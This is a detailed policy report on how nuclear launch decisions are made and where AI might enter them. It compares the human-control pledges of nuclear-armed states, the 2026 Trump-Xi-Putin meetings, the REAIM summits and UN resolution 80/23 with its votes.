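# Human control over nuclear launch decisions as an international norm for AI

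## How a nuclear launch is decided and where AI could enter

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed, in differing words, the principle that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, however their armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI). These pledges are political statements rather than treaty law, and the governments that made them have not agreed on definitions or limits for AI tools in nuclear operations, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026).

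What such a pledge covers depends on how a launch happens. A leader's launch order passes down a chain of people. As Lin (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, no known arrangement has a button that sends a signal straight to a missile's engines, though this is the popular picture. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, people and procedures that carry warnings up to the leader and orders down to the weapons. The US version has about 250 separate systems, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). The US Department of Defense assigns it five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, force direction (carrying out an order to launch or to stop) and force management (training, deployment and upkeep).

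Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe the basic requirement for these systems as "always/never". The weapons must always fire when the President orders it, under any conditions, and must never fire by accident or without that order. These demands conflict because each added safeguard against an unauthorized launch could also block an authorized one.

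### Written rules and trained models

In the late 1950s, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, an American air-defense system, used one of the first computer networks to connect the centers that controlled interceptor aircraft and anti-aircraft missiles. *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) lists other Cold War uses of computers: logistical planning for launch orders, missile targeting and guidance, and parts of early warning, where computers supplied information and people judged whether an attack was under way.

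All of this was rule-based automation. Programmers specified in advance how the computer should respond to each kind of input, such as raising an alert if a satellite detected a heat source above a certain brightness over a known missile field. Such a program works well on the inputs its programmers anticipated and badly on anything else. When it fails, an engineer can in principle trace the path from input to output and find the faulty instruction.

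In machine learning, engineers give a program a large set of examples instead of written instructions. A training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the examples. The finished model then applies those parameters to new inputs. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained the same way and can contain billions or even trillions of parameters. Any rules a trained model follows are in its parameters, and people generally cannot put them into readable form.

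The errors of a trained model are harder to foresee than those of a written rule. An inspector can read a rule and ask what would make it fail, but mostly has to test a trained model by trying inputs and looking at the results. A model that passes thousands of trials may still fail on a case that differs from its training data in a way nobody anticipated. Saltini gives the example of an image-recognition model that confidently identifies an object that is not there, which in a warning system could be a missile. She adds that methods exist for making a model's reasoning understandable, but that (as of early 2025) they reduce performance somewhat.

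AI would also have little data on nuclear war to learn from. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that nuclear weapons have been used in war only twice and that leaders have seriously considered using them in few other crises. A model for nuclear decisions would therefore have to learn largely from war games, simulations and theory. The older software has produced false alarms too, but engineers can usually explain afterwards what went wrong with it.

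### One launch, step by step

The United States is the best documented case. Suppose that another state has fired missiles at US territory.

Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rising missiles within minutes of lift-off. Ground radars, at sites that include Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom, then track them in mid-flight. This overlap is deliberate. Because the satellites and radars work on different physical principles, a fault or natural event that causes a false reading in an infrared sensor is unlikely to cause the same error in a radar at the same time. Much of the signal processing is already automatic. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) suggest in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* that machine learning could merge the streams of data faster and help to tell warheads from decoys. It could also search satellite images for launch preparations.

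Next, people have to decide what the signals mean. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its 2020 handbook on nuclear matters, sets out the procedure. Staff combine the sensor reports with intelligence. They look at automated displays of the event and confirm them in voice conferences with the sensor sites, which gives someone at the radar the chance to contradict the display. The commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace defense command, then judges whether an attack on North America is in progress. A trained model could do much of the combining and estimate the probability that an attack is real. The commander would still make the judgment, but he would already have seen the model's estimate, so the risk of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking) begins at this stage.

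In an emergency conference, the defense secretary and the most senior officers, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, then brief the President on the assessment and the options. In the worst case, the President may have less than ten minutes to decide. A military aide stays close by with the "football", a satchel that reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. The President can choose one of these plans or, if time allows, ask Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for US nuclear forces, to draw up another.

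Decision support fits naturally at this stage. This is software that sorts data, assesses a situation or proposes options to the people who decide. A language model could summarize incoming reports, draft courses of action and set out their likely consequences. Other software could revise target lists as the attack unfolds, which Saltini and colleagues call adaptive targeting. In their example, a warning system detects a new launch, decision-support software works out the trajectory and likely impact, and targeting software reorders the targets. They expect AI to matter most in warning and decision support, and less in targeting.

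A language model's output could also reach the conference without anyone having installed a model there. Shanahan is concerned that when analysts use a model for ordinary, non-nuclear work, its output may enter a broader assessment and then a nuclear briefing without a label identifying its source. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

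The President alone decides whether to launch. The Congressional Research Service, in its primer on launch authority, states that neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Officers are required to obey only lawful orders, but doubts about legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. Sole authority rests largely on policy tradition, which the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces to a 1948 National Security Council paper. Critics object to how few checks the President faces. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) describes a system built to remove obstacles to a launch rather than to make leaders deliberate. There is hardly any dispute about AI at this step. Lin finds no serious proposal to let a computer decide whether to launch, and the disputes about AI concern the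 steps before and after that decision.

Once the President has decided to launch, he has to prove his identity. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) reconstructs the procedure from official papers and former officials' accounts. An officer at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon reads out a challenge code, and the President answers from a card nicknamed the "biscuit". The Pentagon center then converts the order into an emergency action message, a string of reportedly about 150 letters and numbers. The message shows that the order is genuine, specifies the plan and timing, and includes the codes that unlock missiles and warheads. Strategic Command's operations center in Nebraska passes the message to the forces, and a command aircraft can take over if that center is out of action.

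Matching codes requires exact answers, so a model that gives probable ones has little to offer there. AI could be more useful for getting the message through a damaged or jammed network. Saltini and colleagues argue that communications are well suited to AI because people cannot reroute traffic at the speed a nuclear attack would demand. Such software would have no role in the decision to launch, but an error in it could delay or lose an order, including an order to stop.

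At the end of the chain, at least two crew members check the message against a sealed card kept in a safe. To fire a land-based missile, four officers in two separate launch capsules normally turn their keys at the same moment. On a submarine, the captain and the executive officer each enter a combination to open a double safe, and four people take part in the launch. This human control differs from the President's because it stops any one person from launching without an order but gives the crew no say over whether to carry out a valid one. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) shows that Strategic Command puts a figure on the crews' reliability, defined as the probability that they receive a valid message and do everything needed to commit the weapon. Automation at this stage is mostly in the missile's guidance. Machine learning would probably be used for routine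 tasks, such as predicting which parts of a missile are about to fail.

### In the loop, on the loop, and ahead of time

The usual shorthand for human control comes from a definition the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012 for weapons in general. A person is "in the loop" if weapon systems "require human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". A person "on the loop" watches a system that acts by itself, and can stop it. When the person is out of the loop, the system acts without human authorization or supervision.

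The American launch sequence has people in the loop at several points, including the NORAD commander, the President, the launch crews and the officer who checks the codes. With a human on the loop instead, the system would send the order automatically unless somebody canceled it. But the definition fits the end of the sequence better than the beginning, because a warning system does not select or engage targets. A government could automate every step from satellite detection to the recommendation, leave the President to say yes or no, and still claim to have a human in the loop.

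How much a state relies on warning of an attack depends on its launch posture. Under launch on warning, a state is ready to fire after its sensors report an attack and before any warheads land. The United States keeps this option, although nothing requires a president to use it, and submarines at sea could retaliate later. This posture matters for AI because a state could take an irreversible act based on sensor data and any software that interpreted it. A government that waits for the first detonation has simpler and much more certain evidence.

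Pre-delegation means that a leader authorizes lower-ranking people in advance to launch under stated conditions. According to Lewis and Tertrais, US combatant commanders held such authority from 1957 to 1968, in case the President had no time to decide or could not be reached. The NORAD commander had a narrower version until 1992, for low-yield defensive weapons over US and Canadian territory or waters. A promise of human control does not by itself exclude pre-delegation, since a general acting on such authority is human. It is harder to say whether the promise would exclude Perimeter, the Soviet and now Russian system for passing on a retaliatory order if the leadership has been destroyed.

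### How much AI is already there

Nobody outside government can say with confidence whether nuclear states are integrating AI into their nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. Two months earlier, Saltini and colleagues had judged it highly likely that integration was under way. Part of their evidence is weak. They cite agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic test models with US nuclear laboratories, but those laboratories research weapons and materials and do not run the warning or launch networks.

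Their better evidence is that in 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then the head of Strategic Command, told Congress that AI was "central" to modernizing NC3, while human judgment would remain the final authority. Shanahan himself quotes testimony from Cotton that the command will use AI to speed up decision-making. That is hard to reconcile with a complete absence of intent, unless Shanahan's sentence depends mostly on the word "directly". But Cotton was describing a plan, which does not show that any particular model is in service.

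### Who can give the order in the nine states

The nine nuclear-armed states are the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. In practically all of them, a single leader appears to have the authority to order nuclear use, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making*. The procedures around that leader differ from state to state.

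Russian military doctrine gives the decision to the president, but he prepares the authorization together with the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. Lewis and Tertrais leave open whether the minister or the chief could block it. The Russian briefcase, the *Cheget*, is a communication device, whereas the American "football" mainly holds the strike options. In Britain only the prime minister can authorize use but, given the tradition of cabinet government, would probably consult senior ministers if there were time.

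India and Pakistan have formal bodies for deciding on nuclear launches. India's Nuclear Command Authority has a Political Council, chaired by the prime minister, and an Executive Council that supports it. Pakistan's prime minister leads its National Command Authority, while the Strategic Plans Division is in charge of nuclear matters in practice. As a rough guide, a single leader decides in France, China, Israel and North Korea. This is least certain for Israel, which has never officially acknowledged its arsenal.

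The nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems these leaders rely on also differ, and so do the ways AI could enter them. The United States and Russia have to fit new software into large Cold War systems without switching them off. China's NC3 is simpler and has less old hardware, so Saltini and colleagues expect it can adopt current technology faster. India and Pakistan keep their command hubs near their political centers and have less infrastructure, so the failure of one site or system could do more damage.

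## What the nuclear-armed states have said, and in what words

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed governments have promised human control over nuclear launch decisions. Most of these launch pledges are a sentence or two in a longer document about something else. The governments have published little to explain them, so the wording is the best available evidence of how much each government has promised.

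### An American proposal and three allied texts

The proposal came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress. In 2021 it recommended that the United States and other key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's record of the pledges. The commission also wanted the United States to talk separately with Russia and China about how AI might affect stability in a crisis.

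In *Nukes and AI*, a recorded ChinaTalk conversation, Chris McGuire, who worked for the commission and then at the White House, explains the wording. The commission wanted to restrict AI's role in the decision to use nuclear weapons. People sometimes turn this into "no AI in NC3", which McGuire calls "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to bring large benefits in early warning and detection. In mid-2021 he suggested that the White House promise not to use AI for nuclear decisions. He recalls that Defense Department officials found the idea strange because they could not see why anyone would do that. By his account, the sentence got into the administration's Nuclear Posture Review, the main public statement of US nuclear policy, almost because the officials had bigger things to argue about.

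Britain published the first such commitment in its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022, in which the government promised to maintain "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times. It added that this would hold "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which leaves room for AI in those systems. The word "political" places control with the government of the day, whereas most of the later texts would allow any human to exercise it, including a military officer. Britain also urged the other nuclear-armed states to make similar commitments.

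Two months later France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a joint working paper to the Review Conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), a periodic meeting of the treaty's parties. They committed to "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use. In its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for the same kinds of action, and specified that this applied to a president's decision to end nuclear use as well as to start it.

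Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control on the US National Security Council, says in the ChinaTalk conversation that the American sentence was the first from any of the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognizes. He says Britain and France adopted versions later that year, but the publication dates are in the opposite order. He may be counting from the drafting of the review, since McGuire made his suggestion in 2021.

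The word "informing" makes the allied formula much wider than the commission's. In the American launch sequence, the actions that inform the President's decision include processing the satellite and radar data, judging whether the attack is real and preparing the options. Read literally, the formula requires a person in the loop at each of these steps that is critical. Yet computers already do much of the signal processing by themselves, and McGuire wants AI throughout the system. Whether the formula allows this automation depends on which steps count as "critical".

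### The Biden-Xi sentence

American officials spent a couple of years trying to get a similar statement from China, according to Vaddi. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also discussed the need to consider the risks of military AI more carefully.

Each government put the same sentence in its own readout, the summary it issues after a meeting, but they did not sign anything. Vaddi counts this as a win by the standards of US-Chinese arms control, and McGuire notes that Chinese officials rarely commit to anything on nuclear policy. But Vaddi also says, "I wouldn't call it an agreement". He thinks the sentence showed that the two countries had the same intent.

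The sentence is much narrower than the wording the United States had adopted two years earlier. It covers the decision but not the actions that inform it or carry it out. A government could therefore automate everything up to the leader's decision and still comply.

The 2024 sentence also does not limit automation after the decision. Vaddi imagines a president who approves a general option in a war with China, after which autonomous systems already in the region find and strike their targets without individual approval. He stresses that the United States has no such nuclear delivery systems and that he is thinking some 30 years ahead. This arrangement would easily fit the 2024 sentence, but it would be hard to square with the promise of a human in the loop for "executing" the President's decisions.

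It is also unclear how many decisions the Biden-Xi sentence covers. McGuire insists that a human must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons. After that, he expects leaders to delegate and AI to make many choices, "potentially even including employment decisions". This is one former official's view. The Biden-Xi wording does not limit the sentence to first use, but the two governments did not rule out McGuire's reading.

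The Biden-Xi sentence also does not define "control" or specify which human must have it, which leaves room for pre-delegation. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, finds China's definition of human control unclear. She also notes that the two countries are not equally open about NC3, which makes it difficult to tell at which stages of a nuclear decision the principle would apply. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes that the two governments agree on a definition, so that they cannot use identical language to justify different levels of machine autonomy. In the same article, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution proposes that only humans have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other side's nuclear command networks.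 An AI system that attacked such a network by itself could set off a nuclear crisis without violating the Biden-Xi sentence, because it would not have decided to use a nuclear weapon.

### Later national statements

Congress wrote its own version into section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, which became law in December 2024. Under that section, it is US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise" a principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. A positive action is a step a person must take before anything happens, such as turning a key. The section covers how a launch decision is carried out, whereas the Biden-Xi sentence covers the decision itself. It assumes that the President decides and does not address how he gets his information.

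In a December 2024 comment on UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, about AI in the military domain, Russia called human control over weapons that use AI "an important constraint" and described several ways to exercise it. It also said that the human decision-maker is responsible for the use of force. But it objected to putting terms such as "meaningful human control", "predictability" and "explainability" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them.

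Pakistan used the phrase that Russia rejects. In its submission under the resolution, it noted that some states had committed themselves to "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions", said it supports this principle, and urged "all nuclear-weapon states" to endorse it. In the NPT, which Pakistan has not joined, "nuclear-weapon states" refers only to the five states the treaty recognizes as such. Pakistan's submission is therefore closer to endorsing other countries' promises than to making one about its own weapons. But Pakistan has also endorsed the wider "informing and executing" formula through REAIM, a series of intergovernmental summits on military AI.

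In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, China called for human beings to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control. Saalman notes that China used the phrase "relevant weapon systems" at the United Nations in 2021, before it joined the United States in the explicitly nuclear sentence of 2024. She takes the return to this older, more general language as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and may change. The change could also be read as an expansion, since nuclear weapons are surely relevant weapons. Saalman's reading seems better, because the text no longer mentions the decision to use nuclear weapons, and a person can take ultimate responsibility for a choice that a machine made.

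India was late to address the subject. In February 2026, Saalman described Indian AI envoys and task forces as reluctant to discuss nuclear applications at all, let alone commitments. That same month, Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". On 19 October 2026, Manish Tewari, an Indian member of parliament, told the United Nations that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions" and that humans "should" take the decision to use nuclear weapons. His words were milder than the sharp warning described in News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). His statement was also narrower than Misri's, whose "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" could include decisions about alert levels or deployment. Because Tewari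 said "should" where Misri had said "will", his statement reads more like a principle for everybody than a guarantee from India.

Three of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states also addressed human control in their national reports to the 2026 NPT Review Conference. France referred to the joint commitment of August 2022. Russia reported that people and their judgment have a "decisive role" in nuclear matters and that its top military and political leaders exercise "strict oversight". These quotations come from an unofficial machine translation, so their exact wording is weak evidence. Still, a "decisive role" is less than sole authority, and "oversight" could describe a person on the loop. It is harder to say whether Perimeter is consistent with such a statement.

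The American report of May 2026 mattered because the Trump administration had not issued a posture review in 2025 to replace Biden's. It kept the phrase "in the loop" and the reference to both starting and ending nuclear use. The one change is that the 2022 review promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions, while the 2026 report promises one "for informing and executing" them. The shorter version could be stricter, since it no longer exempts actions that are not critical, or looser, since one person somewhere in the process of informing the President might be enough. The Arms Control Association treats the new wording as a reaffirmation, and nothing public suggests that the administration meant to change the policy.

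The conference ended without consensus on an outcome document (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026), so the three reports remain separate national statements.

### The wordings side by side

The table lists the texts above by date, with Pakistan's undated submission placed beside Russia's comment on the same UN resolution. Most of the wording comes from the Arms Control Association's record.

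| Text | What humans are to control | Which humans | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK defence AI strategy, June 2022 | The country's nuclear weapons as a whole | Political leaders | National policy paper |
| France, UK and US, August 2022 | The critical actions that inform and execute the decision | Unspecified | Joint working paper |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | The critical actions that inform and execute decisions to start or end nuclear use | The President decides; "a human" is in the loop for the rest | National policy |
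| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Unspecified | The same sentence in two readouts |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | The execution of the decision | The President decides; unspecified people act | Policy statement in a US statute |
| Russia's UN comment, December 2024 | The operation of weapons that use AI | The human decision-maker | Comment on a resolution |
| Pakistan's UN submission | Decisions on nuclear use | Unspecified | Support for a principle |
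| China's white paper, November 2025 | "All relevant weapons systems" | "Human beings" | National policy paper |
| India, February 2026 | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Unspecified | Conference statement |
| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | Informing and executing decisions to start or end nuclear use | The President decides; "a human" is in the loop for the rest | National report |
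| Russian report to the NPT conference, 2026 | "The field of nuclear weapons" | Top military and political leaders oversee | National report |
| French report to the NPT conference, 2026 | As in August 2022 | Unspecified | National report |
| India, October 2026 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | "Humans" | Statement in a UN committee debate |

Only the three Western states, and Pakistan through REAIM, have accepted any human role in the steps that inform a nuclear decision, where Saltini and colleagues expect AI to matter most. The United States is the only one to mention the order to stop using nuclear weapons.

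Saalman identifies another difficulty in the American position. The United States refers to human "control" over nuclear decisions but only to human "judgement" over the use of force with conventional weapons. Some aircraft and missiles can carry either kind of warhead, so it is not obvious which standard applies to their onboard software.

None of these texts is a treaty, but a unilateral statement can bind a state under international law if the state intended it to. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1974 that France was bound by its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Nothing in the quoted pledges suggests such an intention, and Vaddi's remark about the 2024 sentence is evidence against it. Section 1638 is the only one of these texts that is law in any country. A president cannot cancel it by publishing a new posture review, but the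 word "should" gives a court or an inspector very little to enforce, and no other country can rely on it.

The Arms Control Association's list has no entry for Israel or North Korea, though either may have spoken on the subject elsewhere. For Israel, a promise about who decides on nuclear use would come close to acknowledging its arsenal. North Korea's law on nuclear forces of September 2022 gives the country's leader all decisive powers over nuclear weapons, which suggests human control concentrated in one person. The same law provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. It does not specify whether people or machines would carry out the strike, so it is neither a pledge to keep humans in control of launches nor evidence of an AI launch system.

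### Shenzhen, November 2026

In the autumn of 2026 it seemed for a time that China, Russia and the United States might make a joint pledge. On 11 November the *South China Morning Post*, citing unnamed sources, reported talks among the three about AI in nuclear command, ahead of a meeting of their leaders in Shenzhen. Lianhe Zaobao's *中俄美据报争取在APEC会谈前 敲定核武领域AI议程* relayed the report that the talks might lead to a commitment, and that working-level teams had discussed AI in critical weapons systems and a possible joint statement against nuclear war. Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026) went further, describing an agreement on controlling AI in the nuclear field as the purpose of the talks. It also cited Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov's view that Russia was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament but that China opposed having it on the agenda.

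Xi, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met on 19 November and issued a four-point declaration. The official text, in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), covers reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum, the immunity of state officials from international courts, and nuclear war. The fourth point repeats the old formula that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The text does not mention AI. The reporter Tom Ozimek found similar versions from the White House and the Russian and Chinese foreign ministries, differing mainly in the order of the names, so it is unlikely that one government left out a sentence on AI.

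The promised dialogue could still take up the subject. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* reports that the leaders set no time for the dialogue, though the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said working-level coordination would continue. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply.

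Trump and Xi also met separately that day, and the claim of a new understanding on military AI comes from this meeting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had been in Shenzhen, described it to CNBC the next day. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report in AsiaOne, quotes him as saying the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Bessent added that it should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

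By contrast, in the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The remark is about AI in general and does not refer to military decisions, and Xinhua does not report that Trump accepted it. Xi had already used the phrase "under human control" at the White House on 24 September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), so it did not originate in the Shenzhen talks. In Xinhua's longer Korean-language account, *中 시 주석, 트럼프 대통령과 회견..."건설적 전략 안정 관계 구축하자* (2026), Trump lists super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as a field in which the two countries should cooperate more. Neither Xinhua account contains a pledge about weapons.

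Trump was vaguer than Bessent. At a news conference on 20 November, he said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details (WFTV, *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*). None of the written statements released after the talks included the understanding Bessent described, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had yet explained how the understanding would work.

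Bessent's statement is wider than the 2024 sentence in one way and weaker in others. It covers all major military operations, which would include a nuclear launch, although he did not use the word "nuclear" in the remarks that Reuters quotes. But a human who is merely "involved" may have much less power than one who is in control, since even an officer who passes on a machine's recommendation is involved. More important, the evidence for the agreement is an American official's description of it on television. Vaddi was impressed that both governments published the same sentence in 2024, which they did not do in November 2026. It is quite possible that Trump and Xi agreed on something close to what Bessent said, but until China confirms it, the 2024 sentence remains the last wording on human control over nuclear use that both governments have published.

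The United States and China have opportunities to go further. In September, the White House said that a US-Chinese "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). As of the end of November, Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The unfinished business Reuters listed for that meeting was about tariffs.

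### The consultations among the five

The five recognized nuclear-weapon states, or P5, also talk to one another as a group. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association saw no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states about how to implement or enforce human control. The title of its *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) indicates that the five were holding consultations by the autumn.

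The evidence that these consultations deal with AI is thin. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* attributes to the Association a report that the five are discussing strategic stability and AI risks behind closed doors, within the NPT review process and without the non-nuclear states. Pravda.Ru is a weak source for such a claim, and the Association's July list contains no joint statement on human control by all five. A joint text would change most for Russia, the only one of the five for which the list shows no pledge shared with another nuclear-armed state. France, the United Kingdom and the United States made a joint commitment in August 2022, and China shares a one-sentence pledge with the United States.

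## The Political Declaration, the REAIM summits and the UN vote

The P5 have made no joint pledge on human control, and the most widely supported texts on it come from groups made up mostly of governments without nuclear weapons. The United States started the first of these efforts in February 2023, when it published the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding list of practices for other governments to endorse.

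The February text contained the "informing and executing" formula that the United States had adopted with France and Britain six months earlier. American officials then discussed the text with other governments and published a revised version in November 2023, without the nuclear clause. Endorsing the Political Declaration therefore does not commit a state to human control over nuclear launch decisions. By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including France and Britain. Saalman reports that China and India did not endorse it.

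The published declaration does not explain the change. American policy had not changed, since the United States repeated the formula at the United Nations in October 2025 and kept most of it in its report to the NPT conference in May 2026. Perhaps American negotiators saw little point in asking dozens of states without nuclear weapons to make a commitment about launching them. Or the formula's reference to "sovereign decisions" on nuclear use may have discouraged some of these states. A government that wants nuclear weapons abolished may not want to sign a text that seems to accept their use as the owner's choice. Zimbabwe (2025) expressed a similar concern when it explained its vote at the United Nations, saying that it supported human control, but "not as a license for any use or threat of use of nuclear weapons".

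The next REAIM summit is evidence for the second explanation. The Netherlands had hosted the first one in The Hague in February 2023. The governments that met in Seoul in September 2024 included the nuclear formula in their closing document, the Blueprint for Action, and added that it was without prejudice to the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons. Some 60 governments endorsed the document. Most of them have no nuclear weapons, which clearly did not stop them from accepting the formula, since for them it expresses what they expect of other governments. The Future of Life Institute's *Responsible AI in Nuclear Domain* (2025) counts 60 endorsers, including France, the United Kingdom and the United States. Saalman counts 63, perhaps because a few governments joined after the summit. Pakistan also endorsed the Blueprint.

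China did not endorse the Seoul text. Saalman writes that it did not endorse the Hague text either, although news reports in 2023 listed China among the signatories. This discrepancy matters little here because the nuclear sentence first appeared in Seoul. Two months after China declined to endorse the Seoul text, Xi agreed with Biden on the much narrower sentence about the decision to use nuclear weapons. China may have objected to the broader nuclear sentence in the Seoul text, or to another part of that long document, which governments had to accept or reject as a whole.

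Support for REAIM then shrank. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only about 35 of the roughly 85 governments present endorsed the closing text. France and Britain endorsed it, but the United States and China did not. Even if the text had repeated the Seoul sentence word for word, that sentence would have had less weight than in 2024, when the United States endorsed it.

### What Mexico put to the General Assembly

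A government could avoid all of these texts by not attending the meeting. Every member state has a vote in the UN General Assembly, but the Assembly took up military AI only in 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from the UN's disarmament office. In July 2025 Mexico began consultations on a resolution solely about AI in nuclear command. It presented the draft on 30 October to the First Committee, where all member states deal with disarmament and security.

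Mexico tried to make the draft easy to accept. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Mexico's delegate promised that the resolution would cost nothing and create no new body or process. Mexico had also weakened the text during the consultations. Egypt, which voted in favor, regretted afterwards that Mexico had given up much of the draft's ambition and that the nuclear-weapon states had still not supported it (UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025)).

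The final text is UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It has four operative paragraphs, which are numbered and set out what the Assembly wants.

In the first, the Assembly "demands" that human control and oversight be maintained over NC3 systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". The word "including" means that it also covers older, rule-based automation. The demand applies to all of NC3, from the sensors to the networks that carry the order, whereas the Biden-Xi sentence applies only to the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Assembly did not define control or oversight. The resolution is not legally binding, although "demands" is a strong verb.

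In the second paragraph, the Assembly urges "those nuclear-weapon States that have not yet done so" to publish national policies and doctrines "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" commitments that NC3 systems with AI in them will remain under human control and oversight and will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. It also asks these states to inform relevant forums about the measures they take. This reporting is voluntary and "without prejudice to national security", so a government could withhold almost anything.

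"Operationalizing" is probably the most demanding word in the resolution. The existing pledges affirm a principle, which a government can do in one sentence. To put the principle into operation, a government would have to decide which steps need a person and what that person must be able to do, and then publish at least some of those decisions.

In the third paragraph, the Assembly calls for "common understandings" and confidence-building measures in disarmament bodies and at meetings of treaty members. Mexico and its supporters thus left the definitions for later. The fourth paragraph puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the following year.

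The preamble, which gives the reasons for these requests, quotes the Biden-Xi sentence and urges other governments to make similar declarations. It also quotes the allied formula but attributes it only to France and the United Kingdom, although the United States also submitted the 2022 paper containing it. One paragraph lists technical weaknesses of AI, including malfunction, intrusion, automation bias and hallucinations (false outputs presented as fact). Another mentions possible benefits, but only for disarmament, such as better verification of arms cuts. It omits the better early warning that American officials hope AI will provide.

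Nothing in the resolution forbids AI in nuclear command. The first two operative paragraphs both assume that some NC3 systems will use it.

### How the votes fell

The First Committee adopted the draft on 31 October 2025, and the General Assembly adopted it on 1 December. The results below, listed as votes in favor, votes against and abstentions, come from *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

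| Text | First Committee | General Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| AI in NC3, whole resolution | 115-8-44 | 118-9-44 |
| Its paragraph on AI's technical weaknesses | 94-8-47 | 104-7-47 |
| Its paragraph on returning to the subject in 2026 | 101-7-43 | 104-8-44 |
| General resolution on military AI | 163-5-5 | 167-5-5 |
| Resolution on autonomous weapons | 156-5-8 | 164-6-7 |

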